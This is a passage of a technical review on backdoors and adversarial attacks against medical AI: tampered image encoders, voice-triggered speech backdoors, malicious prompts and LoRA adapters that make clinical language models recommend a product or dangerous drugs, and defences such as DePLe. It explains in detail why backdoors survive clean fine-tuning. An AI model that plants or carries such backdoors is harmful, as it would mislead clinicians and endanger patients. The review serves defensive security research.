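Wang and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 20 steps on a scale of 255, nearly 8% of the brightness range and about eight times the limit in Bortsova and colleagues' main tests. They describe the altered tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but Bortsova and colleagues found that changes to pathology images became noticeable above 1%. A pathologist might therefore notice the changes, though an automated pipeline with no human reader would lack that safeguard. Wang and colleagues tested only single tiles, but they expect whole-slide diagnoses to suffer too, since these combine features from many tiles.

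Foundation models can do well on ordinary image problems and still be open to attack. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve pathology foundation models with ResNet networks under eleven clinically realistic disturbances. The foundation models were consistently more robust, and mid-sized ones did as well as larger ones or better. However, these disturbances imitate what happens by accident in a laboratory, whereas an attacker searches for the change that does the most harm, so a hospital that has tested only for accidental disturbances knows little about how its model would perform under attack.

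*Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) tested four chest X-ray encoders trained to predict the features of one part of an image from another. None was robust by default to realistic corruptions or to black-box attacks, and in the worst case the similarity between the features of an original and an altered image fell to 0.33. The damage varied considerably between encoders, which suggests that the choice of source model matters here too.

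The high transfer rates reported in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) are weak evidence about clinical systems. The study tested seven networks on tissue, skin, retinal and chest X-ray images. Perturbations made on one vision transformer succeeded on another in 84.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. Among convolutional networks, the range was 52.8% to 95.4%. But Curl and colleagues did not fine-tune these ImageNet networks on the medical images, and they counted any wrong answer after perturbation as a success. A network that has never learned the medical classes will give many wrong answers without any attack.

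*SafeMed-R1* (2025) tested attacks on medically fine-tuned vision-language models, which take an image together with a written question. The test covered eight kinds of image, from CT scans to microscopy. With ordinary fine-tuning, overall accuracy fell to about 25–26% under attack, while a version with adversarial fine-tuning dropped only from 91.47% to 84.45%. The difference shows that how a hospital adapts a model can greatly affect its resistance to attack. It does not show how much of the original weakness came from the source model, because the comparison varied only the fine-tuning.

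## Backdoors in pre-trained models and when they survive fine-tuning

Unlike the weaknesses behind adversarial examples, which ordinary training can create, a backdoor exists only if someone plants it. A hospital that downloads a tampered model usually trains it further on its own clean images. This fine-tuning sometimes overwrites the backdoor, depending on which weights it changes and whether the hospital's images activate the part of the network that contains the backdoor.

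### Why clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

If the hospital trains only a new head, the encoder keeps every change the attacker made. Suppose the attacker has altered the encoder so that any skin image with the trigger gets nearly the same features as a melanoma. The new head receives only these features, so the better it becomes at recognising melanoma, the more reliably it will diagnose melanoma when the trigger is present. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) argue more formally in *Regula Sub-rosa* that if the developer freezes every layer up to the one that holds the backdoor, the trigger should work about as often as the adapted model classifies ordinary images correctly.

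Prompts and adapters also leave the attacker's changes in place. An adapter may disrupt a backdoor by accident because it changes the input to later layers. A shared prompt can also contain its own backdoor.

A backdoor can also survive when the hospital fine-tunes every weight. Fine-tuning adjusts a weight in proportion to its effect on the model's error, and a unit that outputs zero on clean images has no effect on the error for those images. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) uses this to explain why retraining on clean data may barely change the weights behind a backdoor.

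An invented example shows the arithmetic. Let t measure how closely part of an X-ray matches the trigger, and let one unit in the encoder compute

a = max(0, ut − 2), with u = 4.

On a clean X-ray t is 0.1, so ut − 2 is −1.6 and the unit is silent (a = 0). With the trigger, t is 1 and a is 2. The unit contributes to a feature

z = r + va, with v = −3,

where r comes from the rest of the network. The hospital's new head reports fluid around the lung with probability p = σ(z). For a patient who has fluid, r is 2. Without the trigger, the model gives σ(2) = 0.88, which is correct. With the trigger, z drops to 2 − 6 = −4 and the probability to 0.02.

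During fine-tuning, each weight moves against the gradient of the loss L, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. With the usual loss for a yes-or-no question and a correct label y of 0 or 1, the gradients for the unit's two weights are

∂L/∂v = (p − y) · a

∂L/∂u = (p − y) · v · t if the unit is active, and 0 if it is silent.

For the clean X-ray, the gradient for v is (0.88 − 1) × 0 = 0, and the gradient for u is also 0. Both would be zero even if the model's answer were badly wrong, so the hospital could train on any number of such X-rays without changing either weight. The rest of the network may still improve. If r rises from 2 to 3, the probability for the clean image rises from 0.88 to 0.95, but the trigger still lowers it to 0.05.

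Real networks only approximate this. Many use smoother units that are never completely silent, so their weights still receive a small gradient. Developers also often use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step whether or not they affect the error. Both can weaken a backdoor, but slowly, and a hospital with few images may stop training long before they have much effect.

### When fine-tuning erases a backdoor

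Fine-tuning can disable the backdoor without changing the silent unit's own weights, because the unit also depends on the layers before it. If an earlier layer changes so that the trigger gives t = 0.4 instead of 1, the unit computes max(0, −0.4) = 0 and the backdoor no longer works.

Yao and colleagues planted a backdoor in the 14th of the 16 layers of a face-recognition network, then fine-tuned different numbers of layers on clean photographs. Whenever they let any layer before the 14th change, the attack success rate fell to 0%. But with a fixed amount of training data, the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs also dropped as they retrained more layers. A hospital that chose transfer learning because it had few images may therefore be unable to use this defence without losing too much accuracy.

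A change of task can have the same effect. If the attacker tied the trigger to one of the source model's labels, such as a dog breed, the developer removes that connection by discarding the old head. A trigger tied to internal features can survive the change of head, but it helps the attacker only if the new task uses those features. This is why the perturbation in the earlier example misled two of the three hospitals but not the third.

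Clean data can also contradict the planted association. Suppose the hospital's X-rays include a metal marker that resembles the trigger, so that t is 0.75. The unit is now active (a = 1), z is −1 and the model gives a patient with fluid a probability of only 0.27. The correct label is 1, so the gradient for v is (0.27 − 1) × 1 = −0.73, and training pushes v from −3 towards zero. Enough such correctly labelled images would remove the effect, but a hospital is unlikely to have them unless the trigger resembles something that ordinarily appears in X-rays.

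### From BadNets to latent backdoors

BadNets, the usual reference point for this research, was introduced by Gu and colleagues in 2017 and planted backdoors by poisoning training images. In its best-known example, a sticker on a stop sign makes the network report a speed limit. Yao and colleagues argued that such backdoors were less of a threat to transfer learning than they seemed, because the source model often doesn't contain the target label and adaptation would disrupt a rule tied to the old labels.

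Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* that tampering with an encoder could affect systems built on it. One of their tests used 3,239 skin images labelled as malignant, melanocytic or epidermal based on biopsies. An Inception-v3 network with ImageNet weights, fine-tuned on 80% of the images, classified 77.2% of the rest correctly.

Ji and colleagues used one particular patient's image as the trigger, with no added pattern. The simulated attacker altered the encoder before the hospital received it, to make the finished system give this image a chosen wrong diagnosis. The attacker did not know the hospital's training data, the design of the head it would add to the encoder, or how it would fine-tune the model. Ji and colleagues repeated the attack for 100 images and counted an attempt as successful if the fine-tuned system gave the chosen diagnosis.

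The attack success rate was 98% in the main test. It settled at about 96% after fine-tuning of the whole network for 400 or more passes through the data, so longer training did not remove the backdoor. Accuracy on clean inputs was within 0.3 percentage points of the untampered system's. With three other head designs, the success rate ranged from 80% to 99%, and 73% of the tampered encoders worked with all of them.

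This is good evidence of an inherited vulnerability because Ji and colleagues chose only images that the untampered system had classified correctly. With a clean pre-trained model, the same patients would have received the right diagnosis. However, the result concerns individual images. Copies with added noise or blur also triggered the wrong diagnosis, but they did not test new photographs of the same lesion, which could differ in angle, lighting and distance.

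They attribute this to the capacity of a large network, which can memorise an exception for one image without changing its answers to others. A face recognition test supports this: the full network was more accurate than a version with half its filters removed, and the attack's success rate was 28% higher on it. In a test on spoken digits, fine-tuning easily removed changes close to the output layer, while changes in the middle of the network lasted. The attack there succeeded every time when they trained only the head, with the encoder frozen, and 96% of the time when they retrained the whole system. Freezing the encoder also lowered accuracy by about 12 points, so the hospital would have been worse off in both security and accuracy.

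Yao and colleagues then studied a backdoor that works on any image with the trigger and can target a class the source model does not yet have. They called it latent because it does nothing until a developer adapts the model to a task that includes that class. For instance, someone could tamper with a public face-recognition model and wait for a company to adapt it to recognise its own staff. Testing the source model would not reveal the backdoor, since the model has no label for the attacker's target.

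None of the four test tasks used medical data. The attack success rate was the share of triggered images that the adapted model assigned to the target class. It was 96.6% for handwritten digits and 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises, although the attacker never had more than 50 examples of the target class. The source model in the iris test had learned to recognise faces, so even a large change of task did not prevent the attack when the attacker had prepared for it. With a single example of the target class, average success ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces.

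Yao and colleagues describe the adapted models as comparable in accuracy to models built on a clean source. This is true of three tasks, but for faces the adapted model's accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 97.4% for the model built on a clean source. A developer who had both versions would probably have noticed the difference, but one who had downloaded only the altered version would have had no figure to compare.

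Full fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor in the skin-cancer experiment but completely removed the one in the face-recognition network. Differences between the attacks could explain both results. Yao and colleagues' trigger had to give many different images the features of one class, and a modest shift in the early layers could spoil that match. The patient-specific attack had to preserve the answer to only one image and its near copies. Neither group tested the other's attack, so differences in the networks or the training could also be responsible. In either case, a hospital can't assume that a fine-tuning method that removes one backdoor will remove another.

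### Heart recordings and brain scans

Wang and colleagues extended the work to electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and to magnetic resonance images (MRI) of the brain. The ECG data came from 44 recordings with 100,389 heartbeats of five types, which the networks processed either as signals or as pictures. The brain dataset had only 253 images, 155 of them with tumours. They expanded it to 2,065 images by adding altered copies.

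The trigger was a small area of an image or a short stretch of signal, intended to make the model report an abnormal case as normal. The attack success rate is the share of such cases that the model reported as normal. Wang and colleagues measured this rate on the 80% of the data used for training and on the remaining 20%, which they call external. The table shows the loss in accuracy relative to the untampered model.

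| Data | Network | Clean accuracy | Loss of accuracy | Success, training data | Success, remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG as a signal | One-dimensional convolutional | 90.8% | 1.5% | 91.3% | 98.4% |
| ECG as a picture | Two-dimensional convolutional | 78.2% | 2.8% | 94.7% | 99.8% |
| Brain MRI | ResNet | 76.1% | 3.1% | 93.2% | 99.2% |

These results come from undefended models. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor would survive, assuming that the defender would fine-tune the model or prune it (remove units that contribute little). When the attacker had prepared for this, the ECG picture network still gave the attacker's answer for 93.3% of the triggered training cases and 97.5% of the other triggered cases. Without that preparation, the figures were 38.2% and 58.4%. A defence may therefore do little against an attacker who expects it, even if it works against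 others.

The test doesn't show how much fine-tuning would achieve alone, because it evaluated pruning and fine-tuning together. It also covered only the ECG pictures and a face-recognition network. The high success rates for brain MRI are evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an MRI model, but not that the backdoor would survive a hospital's retraining.

For the medical tasks, the "external" cases came from the same public collections as the training cases, so they can't show whether the results would hold at another hospital or with another scanner. There were only 253 original brain images, so the accuracy and success rates could change considerably with a different sample.

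### Clinical language models

Developers also adapt language models to predict outcomes from clinical notes. In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) tested backdoors in BERT, an older type of language model that turns text into features for a classifier, and in three related models. BERT was trained on general text, two of the others on scientific text, and ClinicalBERT on clinical notes.

Lyu and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using notes written in the first 48 hours of intensive care. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public research database, and covered 14,068 hospital visits for training and 3,107 for testing. The trigger was a short string of letters with no clinical meaning. They defined the attack success rate as the share of notes containing the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class, and measured ordinary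 performance by AUC.

| Model | AUC, clean model | AUC, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88% |
| BioRoberta | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91% |
| BioBERT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90% |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91% |

The backdoored models did about as well as the clean ones on ordinary notes, and BioRoberta did slightly better.

In a further test, the attack on ClinicalBERT succeeded 90.3% of the time, both in making patients who died appear as survivors and in doing the reverse. The second result is more convincing. About 88% of the test patients survived, so predicting survival for everyone would have been 88% accurate, and the backdoored model's clean accuracy in the first case was only 89.5%. It may have missed many deaths even without the trigger, and those cases would count as successes for the attacker. The second result is harder to explain this way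 because clean accuracy was 89.1%, so without the trigger the model can have wrongly predicted death for at most about 12% of survivors.

*BadCLM* does not test whether a backdoor survives adaptation. Lyu and colleagues planted the backdoor while fine-tuning the models for the mortality task, and did not retrain them on clean notes afterwards. The source models had no backdoor, so this one was not inherited. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

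### Speech recognition and the effect of routine retraining

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, Imperial College London, October 2026) tests a backdoor in speech-to-text models that one person's natural voice triggers. The attacker needed access during an earlier round of fine-tuning and a few minutes of the target's public speech, but no access to the model once it was in use. Ordinary retraining largely removed the backdoor from one model but not from another.

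The main target was the actor Judi Dench. Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, replaced her words with the attacker's phrase in 90.2% of recordings it had not encountered in training, and did the same in 1.7% of other speakers' recordings. For four other targeted actors, the average success rate ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%. None of the recordings were medical, but a doctor who dictates notes could face the same risk. One version of the attack made the model add or remove a "not" while leaving most of the sentence unchanged. It worked on 35% of suitable recordings, and such a change could reverse a clinical finding. It also made the model noticeably less accurate for everyone, raising the word error rate on one standard test from 6.7% to 19.7%.

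Krčo and colleagues tested whether backdoors persist by retraining two backdoored models on clean speech. They used one set of recordings from VoxPopuli, which was unrelated to the attack data, and others from VoxCeleb, the celebrity collection that had supplied the attacker's recordings. The VoxCeleb sets either included or excluded the target's voice. The table shows the share of the target's recordings that still produced the attacker's phrase.

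| Model | Target | Before retraining | Unrelated speech | VoxCeleb without target | VoxCeleb with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium | Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Any clean speech was enough to remove the backdoor from Whisper. Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that takes audio directly, was much more resistant. Unrelated speech lowered the backdoor's average success rate only from about 46% to 32%, and made little difference for Naomi Watts. Recordings of the target with correct transcripts removed the backdoor from both models, as expected, because they contradict the planted association.

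In their limitations, Krčo and colleagues say that the backdoor does not survive clean fine-tuning and is therefore a danger only in models used as shipped. That conclusion fits their results for Whisper but not for Qwen. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*, which reported the study, recommended fine-tuning on one's own clean audio, advice that also fits the Whisper results but not the Qwen results. It is a sensible precaution, but a hospital that took it could not be sure it had worked. The comparison covers two models and two voices, and Krčo and colleagues say they can't explain why the voices differed.

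The silent-unit argument may help explain Whisper's result. After the attack, differences between speakers had become the most prominent pattern in the last layer of Whisper's encoder, accounting for 72% of the variation along its main direction. Ordinary speech from other people would activate this pattern, so fine-tuning could change it, unlike a unit that responds only to a rare trigger. Krčo and colleagues did not test whether this explains the effect of retraining.

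A hospital could make retraining more effective by including correctly transcribed recordings of its own clinicians, since they are the likely targets. The transcripts would have to come from people or another model, because training on the compromised model's own output would teach the backdoor again.

Fine-tuning can also activate harmful behaviour. Krčo and colleagues cite work by Gloaguen and colleagues on language models in which such behaviour stays dormant until a user fine-tunes them. As with the latent backdoors in face recognition, a test of the model as downloaded would miss this behaviour, so a hospital needs to test the adapted model as well.

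### What an attack on a hospital would require

The experiments differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which layers the developer will freeze, and say that a few queries to the finished system could reveal this. Yao and colleagues assume that the developer follows the instructions published with the model, which the attacker may have written. This was reasonable at the time because tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended retraining only the last layer. Because the attack relies on those instructions, a hospital gains some protection by not assuming that an unknown supplier's advice on which layers to freeze is neutral.

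The attacker must also guess the target class. In face recognition, this means predicting who will be in a future database. The guess is easier in medicine, because many hospitals train models to detect the same diseases and public collections contain example images. But a hospital may define its classes differently or combine several diagnoses into one, and none of these experiments measured how much that would weaken a latent backdoor.

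Getting the trigger into the clinic is probably the greater obstacle. For the attacks on ECGs and brain scans, someone would have to alter the recording or image before it reached the model. A person with that access could use an adversarial example instead, or replace the file. The backdoor is more convenient because the same pattern works on every patient, and the intruder needs no computation or technical skill at the moment of the attack.

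The patient-specific attack on the skin-cancer system needs no change to the image, but the attacker must have the image before the hospital obtains the model. The attack therefore suits fraud better than sabotage. A dishonest clinician could keep a photograph for months and submit it once an insurer had adopted the tampered system. The attack would be of little use against a patient who has not yet been photographed.

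Text and speech present fewer obstacles. Many people write in a patient's record, and staff copy passages from one note to the next, so a trigger string could spread without further help from the attacker. A voice trigger needs no delivery, but it depends on sound quality. In Krčo and colleagues' tests with Judi Dench's voice, background noise reduced the success rate from 90.2% to 81.4%, while the narrow frequency range of a telephone line reduced it to 53.2%, with very large differences between training runs. A backdoor might therefore work in a quiet office but fail when the same doctor dictates by phone.

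All the medical tests used public research data and models that are small by current standards, and none ran on a working hospital system. Ji and colleagues' account of memorisation suggests that larger networks may have more room for a hidden exception, and Qwen2.5-Omni, which kept more of its backdoor, is the larger of the two speech models. But the two models also differ in design and pre-training, so this comparison can't show that size was the cause. These studies leave open whether a backdoor planted in the encoder of a medical foundation model would survive full fine-tuning on a hospital's scans.

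## Backdoors in shared prompts and adapters for medical foundation models

Prompts and adapters leave a foundation model's published weights unchanged, and they are easy to share because the files are small. Whoever supplies such a file can hide a backdoor in it, even if the foundation model is sound.

### How prompt learning works

Prompt learning suits models with two encoders, one for images and one for text. MedCLIP, for example, learned from chest X-rays and radiology reports to give an image and a matching description similar features. To classify an X-ray, the user writes a description for each class, such as "a chest X-ray of pneumonia", and the model picks the class whose description is most similar to the image. The score for class i is

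s_i = sim(g(x), t([p; y_i])),

where g is the image encoder, t is the text encoder, y_i is the name of the class and p is the wording around it. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of features, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The answers can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Prompt learning therefore replaces the handwritten words with numbers and adjusts them on labelled images while both encoders stay fixed. It has so few numbers to learn that a few dozen images per class may be enough.

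The text features now serve as the classification head, so whoever chooses p decides where the boundaries between classes lie. In this invented example, features are two-dimensional and an angle describes each image or class. The X-ray of a patient with pneumonia is at 20°, and a trigger moves it to 40°. A benign prompt places "pneumonia" at 10° and "normal" at 80°, while a malicious prompt places them at −10° and 70°.

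| Prompt | X-ray | Similarity to "pneumonia" | Similarity to "normal" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Original | 0.98 | 0.50 | Pneumonia |
| Honest | With trigger | 0.87 | 0.77 | Pneumonia |
| Malicious | Original | 0.87 | 0.64 | Pneumonia |
| Malicious | With trigger | 0.64 | 0.87 | Normal |

The encoder moves the image by the same 20° in both cases, but this leads to a wrong diagnosis only with the malicious prompt. In two dimensions, the malicious prompt would also miss some borderline cases of pneumonia. Real features have hundreds of dimensions, so an attacker can more easily use a direction in which ordinary images hardly vary.

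Such a backdoor leaves the encoders unchanged, so a hospital would not find it by comparing its encoders with the published ones. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that detection methods that look for corrupted encoders also miss it.

When a contractor plants the backdoor in one hospital's prompt, only other hospitals that later build on that prompt can inherit it.

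### From BAPLe to BAPLe++

*BadCLIP* (2023) used prompt learning to plant backdoors in CLIP, a general model of images and text. *BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) applied the attack to medicine. In its scenario, a hospital sends a few labelled images to a service provider and receives a custom prompt in return. It seemed possible that there would be too few images and adjustable weights to plant a backdoor.

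Hanif and colleagues simulated an attacker who changed about 0.1% of the model's parameters and tuned the prompt together with a trigger made of faint noise and a small patch. In a test on colorectal tissue, poisoning 8 of 288 images gave an attack success rate above 90%. The paper calls this a 5% poisoning rate, although 8 out of 288 is 2.8%.

In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack and asked whether a backdoored prompt would work on a different model and whether a hospital could repair it. They used the same four foundation models and six datasets as the earlier study. MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP classified chest X-rays from the COVID, RSNA18 and MIMIC collections, while PLIP and QuiltNet classified tissue images from Kather, PanNuke and DigestPath. They trained each prompt on 32 images per class, with a stated poisoning rate of 5%.

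Their attack success rate, which they call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered test images that the model assigned to the attacker's class, excluding images that already belonged to that class. They averaged it over every possible target class, and the averages ranged from 82.0% for QuiltNet on DigestPath to 100% for BioMedCLIP on COVID.

In eleven of the twelve model-dataset combinations, clean accuracy was at most three points below that of a prompt trained on clean data. The exception was MedCLIP on MIMIC, where it was 47.2% instead of 58.5%. A hospital with a clean prompt for comparison would probably notice that loss. Khan and colleagues took the clean-prompt figures from the 2024 study, so small differences may come from the setup. Some of the models were far from clinical use. For example, BioMedCLIP with a clean prompt classified only 35.1% of MIMIC images correctly.

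Neither study reports how often the same trigger would work on a model with a clean prompt. It might work fairly often, because the attacker tunes the noise on the public encoders, much as in attacks that use universal perturbations. We therefore can't tell from the high success rates how much of the weakness comes from the prompt and how much was already in the foundation model.

### Moving a backdoored prompt to another model

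To test transfer, Khan and colleagues took a prompt and trigger learned on one model and used them unchanged on another. They compared the results with those of a prompt and trigger learned directly on the second model, using two measures:

Clean Accuracy Difference (CAD) = clean accuracy with the model's own prompt − clean accuracy with the transferred prompt

Backdoor Accuracy Difference (BAD) = attack success rate with the model's own prompt and trigger − attack success rate with the transferred prompt and trigger

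Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 0.84 with its own prompt and 0.80 with a transferred one. CAD is 0.84 − 0.80 = 0.04. If its own prompt and trigger succeed on 0.98 of images and the transferred pair on 0.91, BAD is 0.98 − 0.91 = 0.07. Values near zero mean that the prompt transfers well, so a low BAD is worse for the hospital because the backdoor remains nearly as effective after transfer.

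For chest X-rays, backdoors learned on MedCLIP remained almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, with a BAD below 0.1, but those learned on BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP. This may be because BioMedCLIP is easier to backdoor. When Hanif and colleagues used a plain patch as the trigger, without tuned noise, the attack succeeded on 94.2% to 100% of images with BioMedCLIP and 28.4% to 51.0% with MedCLIP.

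Transfer between PLIP and QuiltNet was about equally strong in both directions but varied with the dataset. It was weakest on Kather and strongest on DigestPath, where BAD was close to zero. But CAD on DigestPath was substantial, meaning the transferred prompt also made the model worse at its ordinary task. A hospital that tested such a prompt on its own images would have good reason to reject it.

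Khan and colleagues conclude that compromised prompts could spread between institutions that use different models. They are more likely to spread when several hospitals download a prompt made for the model they all use, in which case the attack doesn't need to transfer between models. Either way, someone must add the trigger to a patient's image.

### Repairing a suspect prompt

The defence that Khan and colleagues propose, DePLe, assumes that the hospital has the foundation model, the suspect prompt and a small set of clean labelled images. It trains a new prompt from scratch to minimise

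L_ce − L_fd.

The first term, L_ce, is the usual classification error on the clean images. The second measures how far the new prompt's class features t_i are from the suspect prompt's features t′_i, averaged over the c classes:

L_fd = (1/c) Σ ‖t′_i − t_i‖².

Training subtracts L_fd from the loss, which pushes the prompt being trained away from the suspect one. In the example with angles, the honest and malicious features are 20° apart for "pneumonia" and 10° apart for "normal". The squared distances are 0.12 and 0.03, so L_fd, their average, is about 0.08. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but a prompt that moves away from a bad one can still be unsafe.

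Khan and colleagues compared DePLe with simple changes to the input image, including blurring and JPEG compression, which remove fine detail and may damage the trigger. The table gives attack success rates, then clean accuracy before and after DePLe.

| Model | Dataset | No defence | Blurring | Compression | DePLe | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID | 99.6% | 59.9% | 55.1% | 5.1% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
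| MedCLIP | RSNA18 | 99.5% | 51.8% | 46.0% | 33.4% | 61.0% | 68.0% |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC | 99.1% | 55.6% | 50.3% | 19.2% | 47.2% | 50.5% |
| BioMedCLIP | COVID | 100% | 91.4% | 88.4% | 54.4% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| BioMedCLIP | RSNA18 | 99.9% | 73.3% | 79.4% | 30.8% | 63.6% | 57.7% |
| BioMedCLIP | MIMIC | 99.6% | 82.1% | 83.7% | 42.5% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| PLIP | Kather | 98.2% | 66.2% | 55.5% | 21.2% | 87.8% | 94.3% |
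| PLIP | PanNuke | 96.4% | 86.4% | 74.2% | 46.6% | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| PLIP | DigestPath | 96.8% | 88.7% | 87.4% | 36.9% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| QuiltNet | Kather | 95.5% | 54.3% | 45.3% | 66.6% | 89.3% | 96.2% |
| QuiltNet | PanNuke | 90.5% | 83.3% | 68.7% | 51.6% | 81.0% | 86.9% |
| QuiltNet | DigestPath | 82.0% | 71.1% | 60.2% | 66.4% | 90.3% | 90.5% |

DePLe nearly eliminated the attack on MedCLIP with COVID images, but with BioMedCLIP on the same images, the trigger still succeeded more than half the time. In nine of the twelve combinations, the trigger worked on more than 30% of images. DePLe usually beat the alternatives, but a hospital could not assume that a repaired prompt was safe.

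Blurring lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 points but left attack success rates between 51.8% and 91.4%. Compression often reduced attack success more, but it also lowered clean accuracy more, from 90.2% to 74.9% for PLIP on DigestPath. For QuiltNet on DigestPath, however, compression gave higher clean accuracy and lower attack success than DePLe. Pixel deflection, which replaces some pixels with their neighbours, reduced PLIP's clean accuracy on Kather to 25.9% and slightly increased the attack's success on DigestPath.

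The attack success that remains after DePLe is unlikely to come from a surviving backdoor, because the new prompt was trained only on clean images. More likely, the trigger also works as an ordinary adversarial perturbation against the frozen encoder. Classification errors also raise the measured success rate, since some images would receive the target label without any trigger. Measuring the trigger's effect on a prompt that was never backdoored would help separate these causes.

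### Why keep the suspect prompt at all?

A hospital with enough clean labelled images for DePLe could discard the suspect prompt and train its own. Keeping the old prompt would save little work, because DePLe already requires training a new one, and Khan and colleagues ran their experiments on a single graphics card.

They argue for keeping the suspect prompt because using it in training improved clean accuracy. On Kather, DePLe's clean accuracy was 94.3% with PLIP and 96.2% with QuiltNet, compared with the 90.8% and 89.9% reported for a clean prompt. This gain disappeared when they removed the suspect prompt from the procedure and trained on classification error alone. They think that pushing the new features away from the old ones also separates the classes better.

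That ablation measures accuracy on clean images. Khan and colleagues do not report the attack success rate for the prompt trained without the suspect one, which a hospital would need to decide whether DePLe makes it safer. If that rate were similar to DePLe's, discarding the suspect prompt would be simpler and equally secure. It would also avoid pushing the new prompt away from a good solution, as DePLe would if the supplier was honest.

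The DePLe paper leaves to future work adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and prepares for it. In the ECG experiments described earlier, such preparation restored most of a backdoor's effect after pruning and fine-tuning, so DePLe's results may be optimistic.

### Shared adapters for medical language models

With language models, people more often share low-rank adapters, known as LoRA. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights W. The adapter leaves W fixed and adds a correction,

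ΔW = (α/r) AᵀB,

where A and B are two much smaller matrices that training adjusts, r is their number of rows and α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs such as Hugging Face hold hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and users often deploy them after only a quick check. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a healthcare review, warns that malicious adapters could insert false clinical information and that repositories still lack strong checks on origin and tampering.

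Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Philosopher's Stone* that a poisoned adapter can make a language model promote a made-up product when answering medical questions. They trained an adapter for ChatGLM2-6B, a Chinese-English language model, on 10,000 Chinese medical question-and-answer pairs, 100 of them poisoned. When a question included a request to recommend an effective drug, the answer named the product more than 92.5% of the time. Without that request, at most 0.39% of answers named it.

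Patients may type this trigger themselves, which removes the main practical obstacle that image backdoors face. But the base model affects how easily an adapter can carry a backdoor, so the result may not carry over to other models. In tests with general-purpose data in several languages, the same basic attack on LLaMA models needed a poisoning rate of about 30% to work well.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for the much larger Llama-3.3 70B on harmful answers to questions about 1,000 intensive-care patients, then tested them on 200 other patients. The table shows how often the model made each recommendation.

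| Recommendation | Adapter trained on clean answers | Adapter trained on poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Ultrasound | 36.3% | 100% |
| MRI scan | 46.8% | 98.0% |

These adapters give harmful advice whenever someone asks the relevant question. They need no separate hidden trigger, so they are not backdoors in the strict sense, and a hospital could discover the harmful advice by asking that question. The attack also needed a large share of poisoned answers, and for some tasks its effect kept growing until about three quarters of the training data were poisoned.

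General medical exams might not reveal that a model has been poisoned. Yang and colleagues poisoned GPT-4o through its supplier's fine-tuning service, and most of its exam scores changed little. They describe the scores as equivalent, but one fell from 67.7% to 61.2%, more than sampling error would easily explain. They did not give the Llama adapters these exams.

An attacker may not need medical data to tamper with an adapter. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes a way to add a backdoor to a published adapter without its training data. Hospitals that jointly train an adapter face another risk because each sends its updates to a central server. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) examines medical question-answering systems in which that server plants the backdoor, so every participant could receive it even if all their data were clean.

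Dong and colleagues tried three general defences, including retraining the adapter on clean data, and none was fully effective. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) reports better results by correcting the adapter's weights while leaving the base model unchanged. However, an attack's success against one base model is a poor predictor of its success against another, so a hospital would need to test the repair on its own combination of model and adapter. Dong and colleagues also searched a public vulnerability platform and found no reports of malicious adapters in circulation. That search is several years old, and if users rarely check the adapters they download, few would have found a malicious one to report.

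## Faults that enter through borrowed training data

A model can acquire a fault from its training data even if nobody alters its weights or adds a file to it. An attacker can place false material in the text or images a source model learns from, or tamper with examples that a hospital borrows for its own training set. Untampered data can also mislead a model, for instance if most scans of sick patients in a collection happen to carry the same tag.

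### Medical misinformation in pre-training text

Language models learn from collections of text too large for anyone to read, much of it from the public web. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) points out that pre-training takes so much computing power that researchers tend to share the resulting models, which clinical teams then adapt. False medical claims in one collection could therefore reach many hospitals.

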